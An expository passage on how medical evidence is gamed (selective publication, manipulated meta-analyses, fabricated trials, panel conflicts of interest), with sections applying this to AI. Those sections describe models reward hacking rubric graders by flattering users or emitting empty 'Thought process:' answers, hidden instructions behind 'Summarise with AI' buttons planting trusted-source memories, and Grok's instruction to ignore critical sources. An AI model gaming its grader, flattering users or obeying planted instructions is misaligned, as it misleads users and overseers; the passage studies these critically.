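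Some companies found ways around the new norms. The maker of desvenlafaxine pooled two negative trials in a single article and changed the planned method of handling patients who dropped out, which made the combined result significant. The article didn't report the negative results of the separate trials until the fifth page of its results section. Turner and colleagues pooled the results from the planned analyses and found no significant effect (P = 0.27).

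Two of vilazodone's seven trials were positive and published, and the other five were negative and unpublished. A useless drug would get two or more favourable results out of seven only about 1% of the time, so vilazodone probably has some effect. But its estimated effect was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's files. Selective publication matters even for drugs that work, because a doctor choosing between two of them needs to know how well each one works.

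Turner and colleagues think registration probably played a major part in the improvement, but they can't separate its effect from those of the lawsuits and bad publicity of the same years. Oostrom's results also suggest that registration helped, but they have the same weakness. The sponsor's advantage was about 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 afterwards. It was roughly zero in pre-registered trials, although the difference from unregistered trials was significant only at the 10% level. Adding back unpublished trials suggested that selective publication accounts for between half and nine tenths of the advantage, depending on how many trials are missing.

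Registering a trial makes its existence public, but not necessarily its results. Oostrom identified 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, and had results for only 23% of them. US law provides for fines, but by 2022 the government had left more than $5 billion uncollected.

### Meta-analyses to order

Many hierarchies put meta-analyses at the top, partly because pooling many trials should dilute the influence of any one sponsor. But meta-analyses cost little to produce because they don't need to recruit patients. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies research quality, reported in 2016 that the number published each year grew about 27-fold between 1991 and 2014, while the number of all indexed medical papers grew about 2.5-fold. He guessed that only about 3% of meta-analyses were both sound and useful.

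Antidepressants were his main example. In an interview for *Reviews of medical studies may be tainted by funders influence*, he told KQED that 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants for major depression had appeared within seven years, and about 80% had industry funding or some other conflict of interest. A study he wrote with Shanil Ebrahim and others found that one of the 54 meta-analyses with an employee of the drug's maker among their authors included a negative statement about the drug in its conclusions, compared with 57 of the other 131.

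The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues in *Is meta-analysis the platinum standard of evidence?* (2011) that meta-analysis itself leaves room for gaming. Analysts must choose which studies to include, how to measure the effect, how to score the studies' quality and how to average their results. Two analysts can make different but defensible choices and reach opposite conclusions from the same literature.

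The choice of averaging method alone can change the result a great deal. Suppose a trial with 10,000 patients finds that a drug has no effect on deaths, and five trials with 200 patients each find that it cuts deaths by 30%. An analyst who weights the trials by size gets a reduction of about 3%. One who counts every trial equally gets 25%. Most common methods fall between these two, and some give small trials much more weight than others do. A company that expects analysts to use a method that favours small trials has a reason to run several of them instead of one large one.

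Stegenga's evidence that analysts with a stake in the result exploit this freedom is more mixed. Of 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking, 39 concluded that it was harmless, and reviewers with tobacco funding were 88 times more likely to say so. But many of these were ordinary review articles that pooled no data. He also cites a finding that meta-analyses of blood pressure drugs were five times more likely to reach positive conclusions if the authors had financial ties to a drug company. The study behind that figure, by Veronica Yank and colleagues, found no such link with the pooled results, so the authors with ties had described similar results more favourably.

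So the calculation seems to have constrained people more than Stegenga suggests, at least in that case. He prefers that experts use their judgement to weigh many kinds of evidence, but that would leave an expert with a stake in the result even more freedom. Readers can partly protect themselves by ignoring the conclusions and looking at the numbers.

Reviewers can also register a protocol before they start, so they can't choose the method after seeing the results. There is little direct evidence on how much this helps. It also wouldn't stop a company from registering a review whose result it can already guess, since the trials are public. Using regulators' files instead of journal articles has a better record, as the antidepressant comparisons show, but regulators hold such files only for some treatments.

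### Trials that never happened

Inventing a trial costs less than running one. In 2012 John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, showed how to look for signs of invented data in published tables. Randomised groups differ slightly by chance in age, weight and other characteristics, and people who make up data tend to get the size of these differences wrong, often by making the groups too similar. Odd tables in one trial are weak evidence of fabrication, but odd tables in dozens of trials by the same author are hard to explain. Carlisle's analysis of one researcher's trials led to an investigation and the retraction of 172 papers, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (2026).

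Carlisle then examined 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* reports that 73 (14%) contained false data and 43 (8%) were so badly compromised that he called them "zombie trials". For 153 of the trials, he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* quotes his finding that 44% of these contained false data and 26% were zombie trials. Among the trials without a spreadsheet, he found false data in only about 2%.

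Both 14% and 44% are poor estimates for medicine as a whole. Most false data can't be seen in a summary table, so 14% is probably too low for these submissions. The 44% is probably too high, because the journal asked for spreadsheets when it was suspicious and later asked for them from all trials from certain countries. One man also made all the judgements. In another field, *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs* found no sign of widespread non-random allocation. But the contrast between 2% and 44% is too large to come only from how the journal chose which authors to ask. Patients' records can show repeated blocks of numbers that a table of averages hides.

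One such trial distorted the evidence on ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. In late 2020 an Egyptian team posted a preprint reporting that the drug cut deaths by about 90%. Reviewers pooled the trial with smaller ones, and one 2021 meta-analysis reported 62% fewer deaths and rated the evidence "moderate-certainty" under GRADE. Jack Lawrence, a student in London, then obtained the trial's data and found duplicated records and patients who had died before the trial began. The preprint server withdrew the paper.

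Andrew Hill, who had led another favourable meta-analysis, redid it with the trials sorted by quality. The risk ratio for death was 0.08 in the potentially fraudulent trial and 0.96 (interval 0.56 to 1.66) in the trials at low risk of bias. A trial of 1,358 patients in Brazil found no significant benefit in 2022. Lawrence and others proposed that reviewers stop relying on published summaries and ask for individual patient records from every trial they pool. Bramley's *Ask, and it shall be given you* (2024) describes a similar policy at the journal *Anaesthesia*, which for nine months from June 2023 requested anonymised patient data and statistical code for every trial it sent for peer review. Few trials meet that standard, and among the 409 highly cited company trials, five listed their data as available to others.

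Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced the effects of bad trials that journals caught and retracted. They found 1,330 retracted trials and 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of them. When they redid 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials, the result gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0% and changed direction in 8.4%. Reviews with badly distorted results had been used in 157 guidelines and similar documents.

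One of the reviews compared granisetron with droperidol for nausea after surgery. Its 19 trials favoured granisetron, but journals later retracted 16 of them, and the other three showed no clear difference.

The 16.0% may overstate the effect of bad data, because removing even a trial with genuine data from a small meta-analysis can change its significance. Xu and colleagues found almost the same percentage for trials retracted for reasons other than bad data, which suggests that much of the change came from having fewer patients. A guideline may also cite a distorted review without using the distorted part. The nausea guideline, for example, didn't use the comparison of granisetron and droperidol.

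Of the 847 reviews, 38% were published after a journal had already retracted one of the trials they included, which is harder to excuse because the reviewers could have looked up the retraction. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) reports that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

Being suspicious of small industry-funded trials wouldn't have helped much here. Only 2.6% of the retracted trials reported industry funding, although two thirds reported no funding source. Lack of registration is a better warning sign, since fewer than a fifth of the retracted trials were registered, but many legitimate older trials weren't registered either. About 13% of the retracted trials came from paper mills, businesses that write fake papers and sell authorship. The mills also sell meta-analyses. *The role of reviewers in the era of systematic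 reviews and meta-analysis* (2025) explains that these are quick to produce because they recycle existing material.

Some reviewers now screen trials for trustworthiness before pooling them, using checklists that cover registration, ethical approval, implausible results and the authors' other retractions. When one group applied such a checklist to 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews of pregnancy and childbirth, it excluded 95. The exclusions changed 14 of the reviews and made an important difference to the conclusions or implications of six. These changes don't show that the excluded trials were false. Paper mills can also game a checklist by registering fabricated trials once they know that reviewers look for a registration number.

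### The same pressure on AI

AI search tools read web pages and cite a few of them in their answers, so people now write pages for these tools to cite. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The page cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not. The same month, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarise with AI" buttons on websites. Anyone who clicked one also told their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

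The evidence on political manipulation is less clear. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten chatbots had repeated claims from a pro-Russian network of websites about a third of the time. Academic researchers who tested four chatbots later that year found false claims in only 5% of the answers. They noted that the network's sites turned up mostly on narrow topics that better sources hadn't covered. Germain's hot dog claim fits that pattern, as do Xu and colleagues' results, in which a retracted trial most distorted meta-analyses that included few other trials. If this is right, a model should be most suspicious of a claim when all the support for it comes from a page or two that nobody else has discussed.

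Retracted papers get into AI answers as well. Mike Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to assess 217 papers 30 times each. Journals had retracted the papers, or the papers had other serious problems. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors. The model had no search tool, so it could not have checked. In a 2025 test by *MIT Technology Review*, Consensus, a research tool that can search, still cited 18 of 21 retracted papers without a warning. After the company added retraction data, the tool cited five. This is a small test, but checking for retractions takes little effort, and most human reviewers still don't do it.

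Models can also game rules. Developers increasingly train models against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that another model uses to score each answer. Zenan Huang and colleagues reported in August 2025 that a model trained this way had learned to start by complimenting the user's question and to praise its own answer, which raised its score without improving the answer. They added a rubric that penalised both habits, and later training runs went better.

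Yulai Zhao and colleagues found a more extreme case the same year. Their grader was supposed to compare each answer with a correct one, but it often accepted an empty opening phrase such as "Thought process:" in place of an answer. The model being trained learned to write little else. Retraining the grader on 20,000 examples of such non-answers removed nearly all the errors.

If a developer turned an evidence hierarchy into a rubric, a model that earned a point for citing a systematic review might learn to cite one whether or not it supports the claim, much as a company learns to supply a trial whether or not it answers a question. Loi's principle of gaming resistance wouldn't catch this, since it concerns rephrased questions. The grader would have to open the review, check that it supports the claim, and look up whether a journal has retracted any of the trials in it.

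## Conflicts of interest among rule-writers and panels

A company that can't produce better evidence may still get a favourable verdict if the people judging the evidence have a stake in the outcome. The US Institute of Medicine defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional judgement (quoted in *Examination of Potential Industry Conflicts of Interest and Disclosures by Contributors*). By this definition, someone can have a conflict without being biased or having done anything wrong.

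### Where an interest can act

A panel member can favour a product without breaking any of GRADE's rules, first by influencing the question the panel asks. A guideline on a new diabetes drug can compare it with a placebo or with a cheap older drug, and the new drug may look good only against the placebo. The panel also chooses the outcomes. If the drug lowers blood sugar but nobody has shown that it prevents heart attacks, a panel that treats blood sugar as critical will judge the drug much more favourably than one that treats heart attacks as critical.

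The ratings also leave room for discretion. If one panel defines "most" of the evidence as 55% and another as 65%, they can give readers opposite impressions of the same trials, and a member who already knows the results can argue for whichever threshold suits them. At the last step, members weigh benefits against harms and sometimes vote. When a panel splits ten to four, as the WHO's did on bedaquiline, the result would reverse if four members of the majority switched sides.

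Readers can inspect a rating and disagree with it, but the panel's choice of questions is harder to scrutinize because a guideline seldom lists the questions the panel decided not to ask.

### How common conflicts are

*Prevalence of financial conflicts of interest among panel members* (Neuman, Korenstein and colleagues, 2011) examined 14 North American guidelines on diabetes and high cholesterol published between 2000 and 2010. Of the 288 panel members, 150 (52%) had a financial tie to a company that made a drug for the condition, as did six of the 12 chairs named in the guidelines. Of the 138 members who declared a conflict, 128 had taken fees or salaries or owned shares, rather than receiving only research grants. Another 73 members formally declared no conflicts, but the researchers found undeclared ones for eight of them.

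On government-sponsored panels, 16% of members had conflicts, compared with 69% on the others. The real gap is probably smaller, because most of the government panels published no declarations. Among panels that did, the figures were 46% and 72%.

More recent figures come from psychiatry. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* defines the conditions that American psychiatrists diagnose, so a broader definition can enlarge the market for a drug. Davis, Diianni and colleagues, in *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR* (2024), searched a federal database of company payments for 92 US physicians who had worked on the 2022 revision. Fifty-five of them (60%) had received payments between 2016 and 2019. The payments totaled $14.2 million, an average of about $258,000 each, though a few large payments could account for much of the total.

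Such high rates are avoidable. In *Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Glycemic Control*, the share of type 2 diabetes guideline authors with financial conflicts ranged from 94% at the American Diabetes Association to none disclosed at NICE, which writes guidelines for England's health service.

### Do conflicts change recommendations?

The best summary of the evidence is a review of 21 studies by Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*. Guidelines whose authors had financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the drug or device, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.69. By the review's estimate, a person would have to read about nine conflicted guidelines, instead of nine unconflicted ones, to find one extra favourable recommendation.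 These figures imply that about 42% of the unconflicted guidelines and 53% of the conflicted ones were favourable. If the unconflicted share is held at 42%, the confidence interval puts the conflicted share between 39% and 71%, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a very large one.

When the reviewers added editorials, ordinary review articles and the reports of regulators' advisory committees, the ratio was again 1.26, and the interval narrowed to 1.09 to 1.44. But they decided on that analysis after seeing the data. In a planned analysis of 17,816 individual votes on advisory committees, members with conflicts were 1.14 times as likely as members without them to vote for approval (1.07 to 1.21).

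More data of the same kind wouldn't settle whether the money changed anyone's mind. Fifteen of the 21 studies compared documents that differed in other ways, such as guidelines on different drugs. Companies may also hire doctors who already admire their products. The first problem should affect votes less, since committee members hear the same evidence, but the second still applies. However, 11 of the studies counted only the conflicts that authors had disclosed, which would tend to hide a real effect.

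Nejstgaard and colleagues used GRADE to rate the certainty of their own results as low or very low. They still support policies that limit conflicted authors, and Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* advises readers to prefer guidelines whose authors have no financial conflicts. This firm recommendation rests on weak evidence, but it is defensible because choosing a competent chair without company ties, when one is available, has little downside even if such ties turn out to be harmless.

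### Intellectual conflicts

Experts can also have a stake in an idea. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a critique of the society's Lyme disease advice, points out that panel members who cite their own research may help their careers, and that people who have spent their lives on a theory are likely to resist evidence against it. Atkins and colleagues, who compared grading systems before launching GRADE, treated this kind of stake as a conflict and declared their links to the systems they were judging as competing interests.

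There is hardly any evidence on how much intellectual conflicts of interest affect recommendations. The only study that Nejstgaard and colleagues found covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Panels that included a radiologist were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine screening (confidence interval 0.92 to 4.77). Radiologists also earn money from screening, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of intellectual conflicts.

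After Connecticut's attorney general investigated the society's Lyme guidelines, the society agreed in 2008 to have a new panel review them, with an outside ethicist screening the members for conflicts of interest. In 2010 the new panel upheld all 69 recommendations. This is better evidence about whether the first panel was biased than a list of its ties, though it doesn't prove the panel was unbiased, since the new members came from the same profession.

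Nobody can apply a strict rule against intellectual conflicts, because everyone who knows a subject has opinions about it. A strict rule against financial conflicts can also exclude useful experts. People who can tell that a trial gave a rival drug at too low a dose have often run trials of that drug themselves, probably with company funding. A panel without them may miss such tricks in company-funded trials.

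Financial and intellectual conflicts therefore call for different treatment. An outsider can verify a consulting fee, and a doctor can give one up. Beliefs are harder to verify and nobody can put them aside during a meeting, so it makes more sense to balance them by appointing people who disagree. The exception is a member who ran one of the studies under review, since their involvement is on record and they can reasonably leave the room while others rate that study.

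### Remedies, and whether panels use them

Neuman and colleagues summarise the standards that the Institute of Medicine set for guideline panels in 2011. Panels should exclude people with financial conflicts, appoint a chair who has none, take no direct funding from industry and publish every member's interests. If a panel can't do without conflicted experts, they should be a minority and should not vote.

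The Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline producers, published nine somewhat more flexible principles in 2015. Experts with conflicts of interest may take part in discussions as long as the panel hears a balance of opinion, but nobody with a direct financial conflict should decide the direction or strength of a recommendation. If a chair with a conflict is unavoidable, a co-chair without one should lead the panel. A separate committee should oversee the rules. Davis and colleagues propose much the same for the psychiatric manual, where experts with links to companies would act as consultants and have no say in the decision.

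For its 2012 guidelines on preventing blood clots, the American College of Chest Physicians put a methodologist, someone trained in judging evidence, in charge of each chapter instead of a leading specialist. It also gave intellectual conflicts as much weight as financial ones. Specialists with important conflicts could help interpret the studies but were not supposed to decide on the recommendations. In 2013 Ignacio Neumann and colleagues reported that compliance with the policy's anonymous voting was low. Methodologists have attachments too, including to the grading systems they invented.

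Compliance elsewhere has also been patchy. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* covers 95 organisations that published guidelines in 2012, the year after the new standards. Of these, 80% had a policy on conflicts of interest, but 63% reported taking money from drug or device companies, and only 51% of their 290 guidelines disclosed the panel members' ties. Bastian (2016) notes in *Nondisclosure of Financial Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* that studies from 2004 and 2010 found about the same rate of disclosure.

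Disclosure alone doesn't seem to reduce conflicts of interest. The American Psychiatric Association introduced a disclosure policy for the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual (DSM-5), but *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) found that panel members' industry ties did not decrease afterwards. On the task force overseeing the manual, the share of members with ties to drug companies rose from 57% to nearly 70%, according to *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (*PLoS Medicine* Editors, 2012).

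The editors also worried that disclosure could make bias worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain and colleagues, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Guideline panels are very different because colleagues can argue back, but a declaration still helps only if someone acts on it.

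### The US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964, and its recommendations affect which vaccines insurers must cover. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members.

Kennedy gave several reasons, saying that conflicts of interest plagued the committee and that it had become a rubber stamp for new vaccines. His department added that the Trump administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. In *The Wall Street Journal*, Kennedy wrote that most members probably meant to serve the public but worked within a system whose incentives and assumptions favoured industry.

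Kennedy's claim to senators that 97% of federal vaccine advisers had conflicts of interest was mostly out of date. He cited a congressional report from 2000 that dealt with a single vaccine. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) reviewed disclosures for 99 voting meetings. The share of attending members who reported a conflict fell from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Most conflicts involved research funding, and since 2016 fewer than 1% of members had reported consulting fees, shares or royalties. Of the 17 members Kennedy dismissed, one had reported potential conflicts, according to Think Global Health. She had run vaccine trials and had recused herself from decisions on those vaccines.

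The true figures could be higher, because these are only the reported conflicts, or lower, because the data include some past ties that no longer counted as conflicts. Lurie, a former official at the US drug regulator, said in a press release quoted in CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers* that Kennedy was right that conflicts matter but wrong about how common they were.

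The replacements had interests of their own. Warren (2025), a Democratic senator and a critic of Kennedy, complained that the first eight included vaccine sceptics, doctors with conflicts and people with no apparent experience of studying or giving vaccines. Two of them, Martin Kulldorff and Robert Malone, had served as expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck, which is normally paid work. This should worry anyone who thinks a research grant from Merck biases a member in favour of vaccines. Rules about members' conflicts also don't cover the person who appoints them. Kennedy had been entitled to a share of the fees from lawsuits over Merck's HPV vaccine, and agreed during his confirmation to pass that share to an adult son.

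Kennedy's argument about shared assumptions concerns intellectual conflicts of interest, and it is harder to rebut. People who spend their careers on vaccines tend to favour them, as cardiologists tend to favour cardiac procedures. But the usual remedy is to add qualified people who disagree, which doesn't require dismissing everyone.

The committee's procedure for handling evidence also suffered. It had used an "evidence to recommendation" form similar to GRADE's. For instance, when the committee considered the HPV vaccine for adults aged 27 to 45, the form showed that benefits varied from person to person and that routine use would be expensive, so the committee left the decision to patients and their doctors. In May 2025, before the dismissals, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. The government doesn't dispute that nobody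 consulted the committee first (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). The medical societies that sued over these changes allege that nobody filled in the form either.

Later that summer Kennedy removed medical societies' representatives from the groups that study the research and draft recommendations, calling the societies special interest groups. The new committee later weakened the recommendations for COVID-19 vaccines and, by a vote of 8 to 3, for hepatitis B vaccination at birth. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11, again without going through the committee.

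On 16 March 2026, federal judge Murphy blocked 13 of the appointments, suspended the committee's votes and halted the January cuts. Federal law requires advisory committees to be balanced, and the judge found that Kennedy had probably broken it by skipping the usual screening and choosing "distinctly unqualified" people. AzPHA's *Issues a Preliminary Injunction* points out that the ruling concerned how the government had made its decisions, not whether they were medically right.

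The government appealed only against the block on the appointments. It says in its *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) that it had argued for any block to cover only as many members as needed to correct an imbalance. Instead, the order left too few members to hold a vote. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that, at a hearing on 6 October, the chief appeals judge said the order didn't explain why blocking the appointees was justified. The medical societies' lawyer replied that the block protected public health. By then the committee had not met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings.

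A complaint about conflicts that affected about one member in twenty has, for now, left no working committee. The existing recusal rule would have dealt with the conflicts members had reported. A conflict rule needs to specify the consequence of each kind of conflict. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes a panel's conclusions can use a minor conflict to justify replacing every member.

### Developers' rules about themselves

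AI developers write the rules their models follow when answering questions about the developers themselves. A user might ask ChatGPT whether it is safe for a teenager, whether a lawsuit against OpenAI has merit, or whether governments should regulate AI companies more strictly. OpenAI has a large stake in all three answers. It also decides which topics get a rule, which worked examples to include and which tests to run, and these choices are much like a panel's.

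OpenAI says any employee can propose changes to its Model Spec. Staff from research, safety, legal, communications and global affairs contribute, and a broad group of them approves the final text. The public can send feedback but doesn't vote. By medical standards, every voter has a direct financial conflict of interest. This is unavoidable for most of the rules, because the employees know the models best, but it is a weakness in the few rules that concern the company.

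One of the three goals at the start of OpenAI's Model Spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate". OpenAI says that its models shouldn't pursue these goals themselves, but that the opening should help settle ambiguities in the rules. If a rule is unclear about how bluntly to discuss OpenAI's failures, concern for the company's standing could therefore influence how someone interprets that rule.

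OpenAI has written safeguards. It promises not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, and says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be as candid about Anthropic's conduct, products and policy positions as about anything else, and should help with a critical news story about Anthropic as readily as with one about another company. But Claude may also consider legal, financial and reputational harm that its own behaviour might cause Anthropic. It would have to distinguish such harm from the ordinary embarrassment of an accurate answer.

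This risk has already arisen in AI. In February 2025 users found that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. xAI removed the line and blamed an employee who had added it without approval.

A few tests have looked for favouritism that no visible instruction explains. In DarkBench, published in 2025, Esben Kran and colleagues gave 660 prompts to models from five companies to test for manipulative behaviour, including promotion of the maker's own products. They concluded that some models favoured their developers' products. However, other language models graded the answers, including models from companies under test. A model might also rank its maker's chatbot first without bias if that chatbot is the best.

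Anthropic reported a related result in December 2025, when it released Bloom, a tool for testing models' behaviour. One test measured how far models favour themselves when choosing among several options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias of the models tested. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, became less biased when it had more room to reason, mainly because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. This is encouraging, but Anthropic was testing its own model against others, and a model favouring itself isn't quite the same as a model favouring its maker.

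Loi's method of changing only the name of a source would give a clearer answer. A tester could describe an invented safety failure, attribute it to Anthropic in half of the prompts and to OpenAI in the other half, and ask models from both companies how serious it is. If Claude is more lenient than GPT when the failure is attributed to Anthropic, and stricter when it is attributed to OpenAI, at least one of them is probably favouring its maker. Comparing the two models matters because a single model might treat the companies differently based on their real records. Outsiders could afford to run this test after every release, and they would be better placed than the developer to decide what counts as passing.

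## Settling disagreements between guidelines

A 42-year-old woman who asks whether she should have a mammogram will get different official answers in the United States, Canada and Britain. A conflict of interest could explain such a difference, but so could several more innocent causes. Finding the cause before choosing a side helps, because new research won't settle a dispute about values, nor will appointing a new panel help if the disagreement is over which trials to count.

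### Finding the cause

Two bodies may simply have answered different questions. Advice for a health ministry and advice for one patient can differ without either being wrong, as with the invitations to have a colonoscopy. If the questions match, a reader can check four possible causes:

1. Different studies. Compare the reference lists and the dates of the searches. One body may have excluded a trial, or finished before it came out.
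2. Different ratings of the same studies. Compare the certainty each body gave to each outcome, and find the judgement on which they part.
3. Different values. Compare which outcomes each body treated as critical, and how much harm it would accept for a given benefit.
4. Different interests. Find out who paid, who appointed the members and who gains from the advice.

Swapping one input at a time can help a reader find the cause of a disagreement. If one body recommends a drug and another doesn't, the reader can apply the first body's rules to the second body's studies. If that produces the second body's advice, the difference in studies explains the disagreement. If it doesn't, the reader can swap the ratings next, and then the values. Sometimes the advice changes only when two inputs change together.

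A conflict of interest can bias a guideline only through its question, studies, ratings or values, so anyone who alleges bias should be able to say which of these it affected.

### Breast screening for women in their forties

The US Preventive Services Task Force, a government-supported panel of volunteer experts, has twice reversed its advice on routine mammograms for women in their 40s. In 2002 it recommended a mammogram every one or two years from age 40. In 2009 it recommended against routine screening before 50 and left the choice to each woman and her doctor, a position it largely kept in 2016. Since April 2024 it has recommended screening every two years from 40 to 74.

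Other bodies' recommendations vary widely. The American College of Radiology recommends yearly mammograms from age 40. A European Commission panel suggests screening from 45 but not before. Britain invites women from about 50. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, which descends from the task force of 1979, suggested in a 2024 draft that doctors should not systematically screen women in their forties, though any woman who wants a mammogram after hearing the facts should get one.

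Different studies can't explain much of this disagreement, because all these bodies had largely the same trials. In 2016 the US task force's reviewers pooled them and estimated that screening women in their forties prevents 0.3 deaths from breast cancer per 1,000 women over ten years, with an interval from 0 to 0.9. The Canadian task force read the trials almost identically, putting the figure at 0.27 in its draft.

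They disagree about what to do next. The Canadians relied mainly on the ten-year figures. The Americans also used computer models that simulate women's whole lives, and so include deaths that early screening prevents much later.

| Per 1,000 women | Canadian draft, 2024: ten years of screening in the forties | US models, 2016: starting at 40 instead of 50, over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer deaths prevented | 0.27 | 1 |
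| False alarms | 368 | 576 |
| Biopsies that find no cancer | 55 | 67 |
| Overdiagnosed cancers | 2 | 2 |

An overdiagnosed cancer is one that would never have harmed the woman, so she gets surgery or radiation she didn't need. Neither she nor her doctor can know this, so researchers have to estimate the number of overdiagnosed cancers from groups of women.

The models estimate a benefit nearly four times as large, and they may be right, since ten years is a short time for counting deaths from breast cancer. But they build in their makers' assumptions about how well screening works. The largest trial in this age group, which enrolled about 160,000 British women, found fewer deaths in the first ten years and no clear further gain after that. The estimate from that trial is that screening about 1,150 women in their forties prevents one death.

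The US task force also had models in 2016, though, so they don't explain why it changed its mind. It gives a service a grade B, meaning it recommends the service, if it judges the net benefit to be at least moderate, and a grade C if it judges the benefit to be small. In 2016 it judged the benefit of screening women in their forties to be small. In 2024 new models put the extra deaths prevented at 1.3 per 1,000 women instead of 1, and the task force gave a single grade B to screening for ages 40 to 74. It also noted that breast cancer had become more common among women in their forties, and that Black women, who are more likely to die of it, would benefit more, with about 1.8 deaths prevented per 1,000.

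These are fair reasons, but a change from 1 to 1.3 is small compared with the difference between the two grades. In 2023, when the new advice was still a draft, Steven Woloshin and colleagues objected in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that no new trial justified it. They added that breast cancer deaths among women in their forties had also fallen steeply in countries that don't screen that age group.

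So most of the disagreement seems to be about values. A woman who dreads cancer may accept a substantial chance of a false alarm in exchange for a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding death from it. Another woman may not, and neither has misread the evidence.

Radiologists also have a financial interest, because they earn money from mammograms and a grade B requires most US insurers to pay for them in full. After the outcry over the 2009 advice, Congress required insurers by law to disregard it and follow the earlier recommendation. But financial interests explain the radiologists' position better than they explain the disagreement between the two task forces, because neither task force sells mammograms.

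### Red meat

In October 2019 a group called NutriRECS advised adults to keep eating as much red and processed meat as they already did. Its two recommendations, one for each type of meat, were weak, and the group said they rested on low-certainty evidence. Eleven of the 14 panel members voted for them, and the other three preferred a weak recommendation to cut down. In 2018 the World Cancer Research Fund had advised people to eat no more than about three portions of red meat a week and very little, if any, processed meat. IARC had classed processed meat as carcinogenic and red meat as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

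The IARC classes concern whether meat can cause cancer, not how often it does, so they don't contradict NutriRECS. The World Cancer Research Fund's advice does contradict it, although the Fund and NutriRECS drew on much the same cohort studies. NutriRECS did not deny that these studies link meat to disease. It estimated that if people ate three fewer servings of red meat a week, one to six fewer per 1,000 would have each of heart attack, stroke and diabetes, and about seven fewer per 1,000 would die of cancer over a lifetime.

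The bodies rated these studies very differently. NutriRECS used GRADE, and the effects were far too small to raise the cohort studies above low certainty. Under the World Cancer Research Fund's own criteria, a link can count as "convincing" without any trial if several good cohort studies agree, larger amounts go with higher risk, and experiments show a plausible mechanism. The Fund rated the link between processed meat and bowel cancer convincing and the link for red meat probable.

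Walter Willett, David Katz and other nutrition researchers argued that GRADE doesn't suit their field. Nobody can assign thousands of people to eat steak for 30 years and keep them to it, so a system that rewards trials will always rate nutrition evidence as weak, however much of it agrees. Some of them asked the journal not to publish. They had a good point about the trials NutriRECS included. The biggest asked women to eat less fat, not less meat, so its two groups didn't differ much in the meat they ate, which makes it weak evidence that meat is harmless.

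The defenders also have a strong reply. Other evidence doesn't get better because a trial is impossible. People who eat a lot of meat also tend to smoke more and exercise less, and the risk ratios in these studies are so close to 1 that a little leftover confounding could produce the whole effect. The cohort studies of hormone replacement also agreed with each other, and they showed a larger effect. Confounding can also make disease appear to rise with meat intake, as it did with coffee and pancreatic cancer.

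Changing GRADE's starting level would probably not settle this disagreement. If cohort studies started at high, as the Australian guidance allows, raters would still have to lower the rating for confounding, often to near low. The critics' better argument is that guidelines should also grade evidence about mechanisms. Experiments on how processed meat damages the bowel are separate evidence with different weaknesses from the cohort studies, and the NutriRECS rating gave them little weight.

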